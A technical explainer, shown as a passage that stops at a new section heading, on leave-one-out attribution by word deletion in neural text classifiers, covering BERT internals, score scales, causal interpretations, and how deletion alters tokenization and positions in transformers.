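# Leave-one-out token attribution by deletion: what removing a word measures in neural text models

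## Text classifiers, tokens and the idea of explaining by removal

Leave-one-out attribution is a method for explaining a single prediction of a text classifier. It deletes a word from the input, runs the classifier again on the shorter text and records how much the prediction changes. The result is an attribution score, which measures how much that word counts for or against a given output. The method is one of the simplest in a large family that explains models by removing parts of their input.

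A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative might give the line "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" a high probability of being positive. A reader would probably credit "smartest" and expect "of" to matter very little. "Bonehead" is normally an insult, but here it names a kind of comedy and is part of the praise. These guesses come from knowing English, and the classifier may have reached its output some other way. Instead of guessing, we can delete one word at a time and compare each of the seven new predictions with the original. How much these comparisons reveal about the model is harder to determine than it looks, and depends partly on how the classifier works.

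### From a sentence to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model used in most of the experiments on word deletion, with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, while rarer words are split into subword pieces. For example, "bonehead" might become "bone" and "head", and scoring the whole word would then require removing both pieces together.

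Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns in training (768 of them in the smaller version of BERT). BERT adds two lists of the same length to it. One encodes the token's position in the sequence, and the other encodes which of two sentences the token belongs to. BERT is a transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed, and a transformer has no built-in step that goes through the words in order. Without position information, an encoder like BERT could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

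The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller BERT, and the central operation in each is self-attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's current vector. To update the vector for "smartest", it multiplies the query of "smartest" with the key of every token in the line, including its own, and converts the products into weights that add up to one. The output for "smartest" is the weighted average of all the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different learned weights, and a small feed-forward network then processes every position separately. After a few layers, the vector at "bonehead" also carries information about "smartest" and "comedy", so we can't simply read one word's contribution from the vector at its position.

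BERT also has special tokens that correspond to no word in the text:

- [CLS] stands at the start of every input, and the classifier uses its final vector as a summary of the whole text.
- [SEP] separates two sentences and closes the input.
- [MASK] hides a token that the model has to predict during pre-training.
- [UNK], for "unknown", stands for a piece of text that the vocabulary cannot represent.
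- [PAD] fills up short texts so that several texts of different lengths fit into one batch. An attention mask normally keeps it out of the computation.

At the end a classification layer turns the final [CLS] vector into one number per label, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With two labels only the difference between the logits matters:

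p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋))

Here z₊ and z₋ are the logits for positive and negative. Their difference equals the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The probability changes steeply when this difference is near 0 and levels off when it is large in either direction. Raising the difference from 0 to 3 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, while raising it from 3 to 6 adds less than five percentage points. When the probability is already near 0 or 1, a word can therefore shift the logits considerably but barely change the probability.

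A BERT classifier is trained in two stages. For the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues used books and English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words. They picked 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides, which makes BERT a masked language model. Because the [MASK] token never occurs in ordinary text, they used it to replace only 80 per cent of the chosen tokens, replaced another 10 per cent with random tokens and left the rest unchanged. They also trained the network to predict whether one sentence had really followed another. In the second stage, fine-tuning, the developer adds a classification layer, which holds the only new parameters, and trains the whole network further on labelled examples, such as reviews with a known verdict. Fine-tuning takes little computation, which is why so many research groups could train their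 own sentiment classifiers and then try to explain them.

### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, in which the vector at each position draws on tokens to its left and right. The GPT models are decoders, in which each position draws only on itself and the tokens before it, which suits them to producing text one token at a time. To classify text with a decoder, developers either put a classification layer on the vector of the last token, the only position that draws on the entire text, or have the model generate a single token that serves as the label, as *Koa-decision* (2026) does.

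Decoders have taken over most of the field, but encoders are still widely used for classification. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) counted 90 million downloads of BERT's smaller version in March 2025 alone. They also trained pairs of encoders and decoders, from 17 million to one billion parameters, on the same data with nearly the same recipe, and the encoders were better at classification. A decoder's larger size can outweigh this advantage. *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) compared 25 models fine-tuned to classify sentences from research papers. The decoders beat the encoders, and the largest decoders did best.

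Nearly all the deletion experiments from 2020 to 2022 used BERT or its close relative RoBERTa, which are no longer the best models of their kind. On SST-2, a standard sentiment test, Weller and colleagues report accuracies of 93.1 per cent for BERT and 96.0 per cent for ModernBERT, a later encoder of similar size. The older results still describe a type of classifier that people use, but applying them to a large decoder needs justification, because its attention runs in only one direction and it was trained differently.

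### Removal as an explanation

Scoring part of an input by removing it predates transformers. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed explaining a classifier's decision on a single case by the difference between its predictions with and without a given feature. Harbecke and Alt (2020) applied this formula to text in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*. They pointed out that the prediction without the feature has no exact definition, since the model only accepts complete inputs, so researchers have to approximate it. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had done this by varying the feature and averaging the predictions. Much of the later disagreement about deletion concerns the prediction without the feature.

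In computer vision, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) approximated removal by covering part of a picture with a grey square. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, they tested whether an image classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They slid the square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball in the same picture stayed visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in an upper layer of the network responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. The car example shows why removal is useful in addition to looking inside a network, since strong internal activity need not be what drives the output.

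An image has a fixed grid of pixels, so removed pixels have to be replaced with something, in this case grey, but a word can be deleted from text without putting anything in its place.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) brought erasure to neural models of language. They erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Their sentiment models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. For the strongest of these, a bidirectional LSTM, "masterpiece" had the highest importance, and the other top words, "sweetest", "dreadful", "stillborn" and "pathetic", were also plainly evaluative.

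The negative scores are more informative, because they mark words whose removal improved the model's prediction. "Bonehead", in the line about the summer comedy, scores −0.82. The lowest possible score is −1, so erasing that word removed about four fifths of the model's loss on the correct label, "very positive". (The formula as printed gives the opposite sign; the tables give helpful words positive scores.) Li and colleagues found patterns among such words. Some describe the plot rather than the film's quality, such as "shame" in a review of a film that evokes shame. Others appear in a concession, such as "revelatory" in a review that calls the film flat apart from one performance. The method thus worked as error analysis, identifying sentences in which the model had given a word its usual sentiment despite the context. However, it scored words against the correct label, which this model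 chose from five only 53 per cent of the time. To explain the classifier's actual output, a user has to score the words against that output instead.

By 2020 there were many procedures of this sort, under different names. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, sorted 26 of them by three choices:

1. how the method removes features from the input,
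2. which behaviour of the model it measures, for instance the predicted probability or the error on the correct label,
3. how it sums up the influence of each feature, for instance by removing one at a time or by averaging over many combinations.

The list includes the two best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple additive model to the predictions on many partly blanked copies of an input, and SHAP averages a feature's effect over different sets of other features. In this scheme, leave-one-out by deletion combines removing one word at a time, closing the gap and measuring the prediction. The grey square method differs only in what replaces the removed part. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), an extended version of the work, connects removal with subtractive counterfactual reasoning, the everyday habit of judging a cause by imagining the situation without it. This connection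 makes the approach easy to grasp, but it does not show that a particular way of removing a word produces the imagined situation.

The choice of removal rule soon became an issue in text as well. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) proposed input marginalization, which replaces a word with many plausible words and averages the predictions. They compared it with versions of leave-one-out that put [UNK] or zeros in the word's place, but not with plain deletion. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Double Trouble*, added deletion to the comparison under the name LOO-empty and found no evidence that input marginalization was better. Deletion was already known at the time (Harbecke and Alt had included it among their baselines), but "leave-one-out" had come to cover several operations. Pham and colleagues cite Li, Monroe and Jurafsky once for setting a word's embedding to zero and once for leaving the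 word out, so the label alone does not show what a researcher did to the text.

### Two meanings of "empty"

The "empty" in LOO-empty means that a single word is replaced with nothing. Deleting "bonehead" leaves the other six words, "the smartest comedy of the summer". If the whole input were empty, BERT would receive only [CLS] and [SEP].

Deleting one word is easy to confuse with emptying the whole input, because program code may use an empty string for both, either to replace the word or as the entire text. Comparing the full line with a LOO-empty version shows how the prediction changes when one word is removed and its neighbours stay. The fully empty input is the same for every review, so the prediction on it contains no information about any of them and shows only which class the classifier favours without any text. Both fit the framework of Covert and colleagues, which defines removal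 for every possible subset of features kept, including all but one and none. Methods that calculate Shapley values, such as SHAP, divide the difference between the predictions on the full and empty inputs among the features, so their scores add up to that difference. Leave-one-out scores need not add up to it, and the two predictions can differ greatly even when no single deletion changes the prediction much.

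### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. The sizes and lengths here are those that Pham and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film-review sentence or phrase positive or negative? | about 70,000 | about 20 |
| SNLI and e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 569,000 | about 24 |
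| MultiRC | Which of several answers to a question about a passage are correct? | about 6,000 | about 299 |

The line about the summer comedy comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, whose two-label version is called SST-2. The treebank has sentiment labels for phrases as well as for its roughly 12,000 full sentences, and researchers use the phrase labels as a record of which words people find telling. E-SNLI adds human explanations to the sentence pairs of SNLI and marks the words that annotators considered important. In MultiRC, the marks cover whole sentences.

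Pham and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers that reached accuracies of 92.66 per cent on SST-2, 90.92 per cent on e-SNLI and 69.10 per cent on MultiRC, so an explanation of a MultiRC prediction often concerns a wrong answer. Deleting one token is also a much smaller change on MultiRC, where it removes about a three-hundredth of a typical example, than on SST-2, where it removes about a twentieth.

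## Computing the score, and three things it could be taken to mean

Let f(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to one chosen label, the target class, for a text x with n words. Let x₋ᵢ be the text that remains after we delete word i and close the gap. The leave-one-out score of that word, as Pham and colleagues write it, is

aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

Both terms are probabilities, so the score lies between −1 and 1. The procedure for a whole text is short:

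1. Run the classifier on the full text, choose the target class (usually the label with the highest probability) and record f(x).
2. Delete one word, tokenize the shorter text and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the new probability of the same target class from f(x).
4. Restore the word and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the others.

The target class has to stay fixed because deleting a word can change which label is most probable. If a deletion changes the prediction for a review from 0.60 positive to 0.60 negative, the top probability stays the same, but the probability of "positive" falls from 0.60 to 0.40, which gives a score of 0.20.

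Suppose a classifier gives "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" a probability of 0.90 for positive, and that this becomes 0.55 without "smartest", 0.97 without "bonehead" and 0.89 without "of". (These numbers are invented.) Subtracting each from 0.90 gives scores of 0.35, −0.07 and 0.01, so "bonehead" counts slightly against the target class and the other two words count for it. With two labels, switching the target class to "negative" reverses the sign of every score but not its size, since the two probabilities add up to one. With three labels, each target class needs its own set of scores, because a word in an SNLI pair can count against "entailment" and for "neutral" while hardly affecting "contradiction".

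We also have to choose the unit of deletion. If we delete only the "bone" of "bonehead", the line becomes "the smartest head comedy of the summer", and the score reflects the appearance of "head" as a word as much as the loss of "bonehead". Adding separate scores for the two pieces does not help, because each score comes from a text that still contains the other piece. For long documents, researchers often delete whole sentences or paragraphs, which uses the same formula and takes far fewer runs.

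Many tools also normalize the scores before displaying them, for instance by dividing by the largest absolute score in the text, so that the strongest word gets the deepest colour. This keeps the order and signs of the scores but discards their absolute size. A text where no deletion moves the probability by more than 0.01 can then look like one where deleting a single word changes the outcome.

### The cost of n + 1 runs

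Scoring every word in an n-word text takes one run on the full text and n runs on shortened ones. That is about 21 runs for a typical SST-2 example and about 300 for MultiRC. The MultiRC text is fifteen times as long, so each run is also longer, and the classifier has to process over 200 times as many tokens in total. This is still practical with a BERT classifier, because the runs are independent and can be batched. With a large language model and a long document, scoring can take far more compute than producing the answer we want to explain.

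Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, worked on this problem for models that answer questions from supplied documents. Their score for a source s, which is a sentence or a paragraph, is

log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s)

where R is the model's original response, Q the question and C the supplied context. The response stays fixed, and only its probability changes. They combined several shortcuts.

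One way to speed up the computation is to reuse results from the full run. Attention in a decoder runs only backwards, so deleting a source leaves the keys and values before it unchanged, and the program doesn't need to recompute them. Averaged over all sources, this halves the computation in theory, and Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times. The scores are the same except for small rounding differences. BERT doesn't get a comparable speed-up, because a deletion changes its vectors on both sides of the gap.

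Another shortcut is to score paragraphs first, keep the highest-scoring ones and then score only the sentences in those. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages. However, the sentence scores measure the effect of deleting a sentence from the shortened context rather than from the original.

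Scoring with a smaller model reduces computation the most. Liu and colleagues used smaller models of the same family to compute the probability of the 70-billion-parameter model's response. Their scores correlated with the large model's at 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 for the 1-billion-parameter model. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse. A more careful method uses the small model only to discard unpromising sources and scores the rest with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources per question included 85 per cent of the sources with outlying scores under the large model.

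Together the shortcuts made the computation up to 300 times faster, and about 30 times faster than generating the response. Liu and colleagues judged accuracy by whether the sources with unusually high exact scores came near the top of the approximate ranking. This test suits someone who wants to find the two sentences behind an answer, but it is a weaker check on the values of the many small scores. Strictly, a score computed with a proxy model describes only the proxy.

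These shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, present an algorithm that has one under an assumption. They assign each unit a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (fully suppressed) and treat the output as a smooth function of these weights. A single backward pass gives the slope for every unit. The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms from derivatives in random directions and does an exact run for the few units whose estimates are least certain. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition they call stability, the number of model evaluations needed for an error of about ε grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the length of the text. They also prove that no method restricted to evaluations of this kind can do better by more than a constant factor.

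Liaw and colleagues tested the idea on only one prompt, with twelve paragraphs, and a model with a billion parameters. After they set aside the paragraph that contained the answer and scored it exactly, the estimated terms did shrink. They note that with only twelve paragraphs, direct computation may well be faster. Because a word cannot be half deleted, they suppress units gradually by masking attention, so they estimate the effect of the mask rather than the effect of deletion.

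### Probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds

The formula subtracts probabilities, but we could subtract any other measure of the output. Pham and colleagues ran their experiments in base-2 log-odds, while Liu and colleagues used log-probabilities. The same change in the model can look large on one scale and tiny on another:

| Probability before and after deletion | Difference in probability | Difference in base-2 log-probability | Difference in base-2 log-odds |
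|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 to 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 3.33 |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

In the top row, the odds fall roughly tenfold, from 999 to 1 to 99 to 1, though a user who sees only the probability would hardly notice. Compared with that change, the fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is eleven times as large in probability but less than a fifth as large in log-odds. Log-probability resembles the probability scale when the model is confident in the target class and the log-odds scale when it considers the class very unlikely. The appropriate scale depends on the purpose. For a classifier with two labels, the log-odds track what the network computes before softmax, while a downstream decision rule would use the probability.

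For a single text and two classes, the choice makes no difference to the ranking of the words. Let g be any function that rises with p, as the logarithm and the log-odds both do. On the new scale, the score of word i is

g(f(x)) − g(f(x₋ᵢ))

The term g(f(x)) is the same for every word in the text, so the order depends only on g(f(x₋ᵢ)). Since g is increasing, the word whose deletion leaves the lowest probability comes first on every scale. The signs of the scores also stay the same. The choice of scale therefore cannot explain a disagreement about the most important word in a review, unless someone rounded the probabilities until several became equal.

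Once we compare or combine scores, the scale does matter:

- **Comparisons between texts.** A word that takes one review from 0.999 to 0.99 and a word that takes another from 0.60 to 0.50 change places depending on the scale. The same happens when we average a word's scores over a dataset: uncertain predictions dominate an average of probabilities, and confident ones an average of log-odds.
- **Sums.** Suppose f(x) is 0.99, deleting word A leaves 0.50, and deleting B or C leaves 0.90. In probability, A scores 0.49 and the other two together 0.18. In log-odds, A scores 6.63 and the other two together 6.92.
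- **Thresholds.** A rule such as "highlight every word above 0.05" selects different words on each scale, and no cutoff is natural. When Pham and colleagues looked for the cutoff at which deletion scores best matched human highlights on e-SNLI, it was 0.1 for words that at least two annotators had marked and 0.40 for words that all three had marked.

With more than two classes, the argument about ranking still holds if the score depends only on the probability of the target class. It fails for raw logits because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a deletion can lower the target's logit and still raise its probability if the other logits fall further. Suppose a classifier for sentence pairs gives logits of 3, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction, so the probability of entailment is 0.84. Deleting one word changes the logits to 2, −1 and −2, and deleting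 another changes them to 3, 2 and 0. The words score 1 and 0 if the score is the drop in the entailment logit. But the probability of entailment rises to 0.94 after the first deletion and falls to 0.71 after the second, so the scores in probability are −0.09 and 0.14, and the ranking is reversed.

Subtracting the logit of a rival class removes this problem, but the score then measures only the word's effect on the gap between those two classes. The word whose deletion raised the neutral logit from 1 to 2 scores 1 for entailment against neutral, but 0 for entailment against contradiction.

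### The effect of an edit

A score of 0.35 for "smartest" means, at a minimum, that if the word had been deleted from this line, the classifier's probability that the line is positive would have been 0.35 lower.

As a measure of an edit's effect, the score is exact. After training, f is a fixed function, provided that dropout (the random disabling of units that many networks use in training) is switched off. The score is the difference between two computed values of f, so it involves no sampling error or unobserved quantities. It is exact even when the shortened text is ungrammatical or unlike the training data, because any strange behaviour by the classifier on that text is a real effect of the edit.

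Sometimes people need to know the effect of an edit itself. Someone whose message was blocked by a spam filter may ask which word to remove, and a tester may want to know whether trivial edits change a verdict. In these cases it helps to report f(x₋ᵢ) along with the score, because the size of the score does not show whether the label changed. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, but a much larger fall from 0.999 to 0.60 does not.

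Deleting a single token seems to reverse the predicted label fairly rarely. Pham and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy by 3.52 percentage points on SST, 4.92 on e-SNLI and 1.10 on MultiRC. The share of labels that changed could be higher, because corrected labels offset newly wrong ones in the accuracy figures.

The score is exact only for one edit of one text. The score for deleting "bonehead" doesn't measure the effect of replacing it with "silly", or the word's effect in other reviews.

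### The information that the word adds

People usually take a highlighted word to mean more than a change in the model's output when that word is deleted. One possible interpretation is that the score measures how much information the word adds for someone who already knows all the other words.

On the log-odds scale, the formula resembles an established measure called the weight of evidence, which is the log-odds of a hypothesis after learning a piece of evidence minus its log-odds before. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues use this measure as the basis of a method for explaining models in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. A deletion score differs from a weight of evidence because f(x₋ᵢ) is the classifier's output for a shorter text in which nothing is unknown, whereas a weight of evidence requires the probability of the label given the other words, with word i unknown.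 If we delete "not" from "the film is not good", the classifier receives "the film is good", which is plainly positive. A person who knew that a word was missing between "is" and "good" would be less certain, because the word might have been "not".

The two quantities agree only if the classifier responds to a text with a word deleted and the gap closed as it should respond to the same text with that word unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning does not train it to do this, because the reviews in the training data don't show where a word is missing.

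Generative models have the same difficulty, although they work with probabilities throughout. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines the importance of a prompt token by comparing the probability of the response given the whole prompt with its probability given the prompt minus that token. A language model does not output the second probability directly. It gives the probability of the next token given all the previous ones, so the paper has to build its score from these probabilities. Running the model on the prompt without the token would be easier, but it would give the probability of the response to a different prompt.

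### The model's reliance on the word

Most users of an explanation probably want to know how much the model relied on the word. The score can measure this only if the output changed because the word was missing. But deletion also shifts the later words to earlier positions and may break the grammar, and the score combines all these effects.

It also requires that the remaining words don't make up for the loss. In a review with both "superb" and "magnificent", deleting either one may not change the prediction, even if the classifier uses both. Liu and colleagues warn of this for retrieved documents, which often contain the same passage twice, and they advise removing duplicates before computing scores. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the model ignores the word or that the word has a substitute.

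High scores have their own complication, as a toy example in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper uses leave-one-out as the reference for judging layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that needs less computation and divides the output among the parts of the network, layer by layer, back to the input. In the example, a network multiplies three numbers, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it multiplies the first two numbers first, LRP assigns them 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies the last two first, LRP assigns 12, 6 and 6, although the network computes the same function. Leave-one-out, which here means setting one number to zero, gives 24 for every number in both networks.

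You and colleagues count this consistency in favour of leave-one-out, and it is an advantage in a reference score. But the three scores add up to 72, three times the output. A score of 24 means that the whole product disappears if this number is removed and the other two stay, not that the number contributed 24 units of the result. Similarly, "not" and "good" can both get large scores in "not good" when the classifier is responding to the combination.

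Two models that give the same output for every text get the same leave-one-out scores, even if they work differently inside. The scores therefore cannot show how a word affected the prediction inside the model. They can support a claim that the output depends on the word in this text. If "reliance" refers to the model's internal processing, we also need evidence from inside the network.

Researchers also use standards other than agreement with leave-one-out. You et al. compared two versions of LRP on BERT classifiers for film reviews. The version that treats attention weights as constants came closer to the leave-one-out scores, but the other did better in tests that insert or remove features in order of importance.

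### Deletion as a biased treatment effect

Pham and colleagues state the doubt about deletion in the language of causal inference. In medicine, an individual treatment effect is the difference between a patient's outcome with a treatment and the same patient's outcome without it. Here the treatment, T, is the presence of word i: T = 1 if we keep the word and T = 0 if we "realistically remove" it. The effect is then

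ITE = f(x) − E[f(x) | do(T = 0)]

The do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that we set T ourselves instead of observing it. E is the average over all the texts that could result. Leave-one-out replaces this average with a single unrealistic text, so Pham and colleagues call it a biased estimate of the effect.

Subtracting the effect from the leave-one-out score gives the size of the bias:

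aᵢ − ITE = E[f(x) | do(T = 0)] − f(x₋ᵢ)

Whether this is zero depends on what T = 0 does to the text. If it means deleting the word and closing the gap, only one text can result, so the average is f(x₋ᵢ) itself and there is no bias. We can run a classifier on the text both with and without the word, whereas medical researchers have to estimate treatment effects because they can never observe one patient both with and without the drug.

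If T = 0 means realistic removal, many texts could result, and the average of f over them will usually differ from f(x₋ᵢ). Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.05 for "the film is not good" and 0.95 for "the film is good". The deletion score of "not" is then −0.90. Suppose also that the words that could realistically fill that position are "very" with probability 0.6, "quite" with 0.2 and "not" itself with 0.2, and that the classifier gives the three resulting sentences 0.98, 0.90 and 0.05. The average is 0.78, so the effect is −0.73 and the deletion score is off by −0.17.

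The charge of bias therefore depends on the word "realistically", which can be interpreted in several ways. Replacing a word keeps the sentence at its original length, but writers who leave a word out often just write a shorter sentence. "The smartest comedy of the summer" is as realistic as any line with a substitute for "bonehead". Pham and colleagues also take the probabilities of the alternatives from BERT, whose predictions may not match what reviewers would write.

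Their formula also counts the original word among its own replacements, so in the example, "removing" "not" leaves it in place a fifth of the time. If we average over only "very" and "quite", the mean probability is 0.96 and the effect is −0.91, almost the same as the deletion score.

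## What deleting a token changes inside a transformer

Deleting "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" removes that word's vector from the classifier's input. It also moves the later words to earlier positions, makes every attention layer divide its weights among fewer tokens, and sometimes changes how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring text. All of these changes affect f(x₋ᵢ) and therefore the score.

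### Splitting the text again

We can tokenize the text once and delete the word's entries from the list of token numbers, which leaves the other tokens unchanged. We can also delete the word's characters and run the tokenizer again, but this can change other tokens because the tokenizer splits the new text from scratch.

For whole English words, the two procedures usually give the same result. Most current decoders use byte-pair encoding, and *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that its tokens do not cross the spaces between words, so a word keeps its tokens whatever stands next to it. The edges of a text are an exception, because many of these tokenizers treat the space before a word as part of the token. "Smartest" at the start of a text and "smartest" after a space are then different vocabulary entries, even with the same capitalization. If we delete the opening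 "the" together with its space, "smartest" gets a new token even though the word is unchanged. In languages written without spaces between words, the characters on either side of a deleted word can also join into new tokens.

Deleting characters and deleting a token number differ more when the token is only part of a word. BERT's vocabulary uses "##" to mark pieces that continue a word, so the second piece of "bonehead" would be "##head". In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", deleting the characters "bone" leaves the ordinary word "head". Deleting the token number leaves "##head", which joins the previous word to give "the smartesthead comedy of the summer". Two programs described as removing "bone" can therefore run the classifier on different inputs.

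The most detailed count of this effect comes from DNA models. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied a test that replaces single letters of a DNA sequence with N, meaning "unknown". DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, so an N inside a familiar string of letters breaks up its token. A 512-letter sequence averaged 111.5 tokens before any replacement, 142.3 after 20 replacements and 253.1 after 100. HyenaDNA, which gives every letter its own token, stayed at 513 throughout. The test therefore measured the loss of letters in HyenaDNA, but mixed that loss with a new segmentation in DNABERT-2. Han and Kim point to earlier work that avoided the problem by removing whole tokens from the transformer's input and an equal number of letters from the comparison model's input.

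The way a string is split into tokens can change the probability a model gives it, though ideally it would not, since the characters stay the same. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimated this effect in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* by comparing strings that had just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that had just missed it. In models with 850 million parameters, a string was about 2.7 times as probable when it was a single token as it would have been if split in two.

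How much unusual tokenization of the input harms a model seems to depend on the model and the language. Zheng and colleagues gave instruction-tuned decoders prompts whose tokens they had randomly split into smaller ones. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 per cent. Models without instruction tuning did much worse and often continued such prompts with misspelled nonsense. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 23.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B. It fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

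Both experiments retokenized the whole prompt, but deleting one word changes the tokens of at most one or two neighbouring words, so retokenization should have a far smaller effect on a typical deletion score. However, a deletion score measures the model's probabilities, which can change even when the model still gives the right answer.

Tokenizing each word separately is an easy way to prevent the removal of one word from changing the tokens of another. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words. According to its supplement, Hase, Xie and Bansal split each text at the spaces, tokenized the words one by one and joined the results.

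### Moving up one place

Even if the remaining tokens are the same, their positions change. Leaving aside the vector for the sentence, BERT's input for token w at position j is

x = E(w) + P(j)

where E(w) is the embedding and P(j) the learned vector for that absolute position. After we delete the token at position i, every later token gets P(j−1) instead of P(j). If [CLS] is at position 0 and "bonehead" is a single token at position 3, "comedy" moves from 4 to 3, and "of", "the", "summer" and [SEP] each move up as well. Five tokens that we meant to leave alone now have different input vectors. If "bonehead" consists of two pieces, they all move by two places. The position vector is part of the input from which the first layer computes queries, keys and values, so the move affects all three.

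Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues measured how sensitive such models are to position in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022). They kept the words of a sentence in the same order but numbered the positions from, say, 101 instead of 1, with [CLS] still at the start. RoBERTa remained fairly good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but BART, GPT-2 and OPT, which also use absolute positions, got much worse. In GPT-2, more than 70 per cent of the sentences had their lowest perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text) at the normal starting position.

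Sinha and colleagues also fine-tuned all four kinds of model to judge grammaticality, entailment and paraphrase, with the sentences starting at the normal position or 100, 200 or 300 places later. Performance fell whenever the test positions differed from the training positions.

These shifts are much larger than the shift from deleting one word. Fine-tuning texts also vary in length and wording, so a classifier has probably been trained on "comedy" at many neighbouring positions, and moving it by one position may have little effect. However, Sinha and colleagues shifted the whole sentence and kept the distances between its words, while deleting a word shifts only the words after it and brings them closer to the words before it.

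Most recent decoders, and some encoders such as ModernBERT, use rotary positions instead. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. As *KVBoost* (2026) sets out, the match between a query at position s and a key at position t is then

qₛᵀ R^(t−s) kₜ

where R is the rotation for one step. Only the distance t − s appears in the formula. If two tokens are both after the gap, they move together and the rotation between them stays the same. If one is before the gap and the other after it, they are now one step closer. Deleting "bonehead" leaves two words before the gap and four after it, so 8 of the 15 pairs of remaining words change their distance. The relative positions in T5 behave similarly, except that T5 adds a learned number for the distance instead of rotating vectors.

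Rotary positions affect only how queries match keys. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) moves stored keys to new positions by undoing one rotation and applying another, without changing the values. Within a single layer, the attention weights change, so the model mixes the same values in different proportions. In the next layer the values also change, because the model computes them from the new mixture.

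The rotation also makes it harder to trace a deletion's effects by comparing a token's key before and after the deletion. *KVCOMM* (2025) compares the keys of the same text in different prompts and reports that rotation alone can change them by orders of magnitude more than context does. It therefore undoes the rotation before comparing the keys.

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested several decoders with rotary positions, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Shifting all positions by up to ten places had a negligible effect on the predicted next word in their three example sentences, as expected from the rotary formula, because a uniform shift doesn't change the distances between tokens. In GPT-2, which uses absolute positions, the probabilities changed more, but the top word stayed the same for moderate shifts. Deleting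 a token from the middle of a text does change distances, so the rotary result is little evidence of what such a deletion does. When Marro and colleagues changed the distances by stretching or compressing a whole sentence, the outputs changed clearly. A deletion is a much milder change, because it shortens the distances it affects by only one step.

Work on saving memory gives some evidence about gaps. Some methods drop part of a decoder's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, during generation. *SelKV* (2026) then renumbers the remaining tokens to close the gaps. Without the renumbering, about 15 per cent of the outputs from models with short context windows fell into repetition loops. With long contexts and more than three quarters of the cache dropped, renumbering could harm retrieval. These methods drop many tokens at once, and the remaining tokens still carry information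 from the dropped ones because the model computed their vectors while the whole text was present. We therefore can't use these results to estimate the size of a single deletion's effect, but they suggest that leaving a gap and closing it can both affect a decoder.

### Attention without the word

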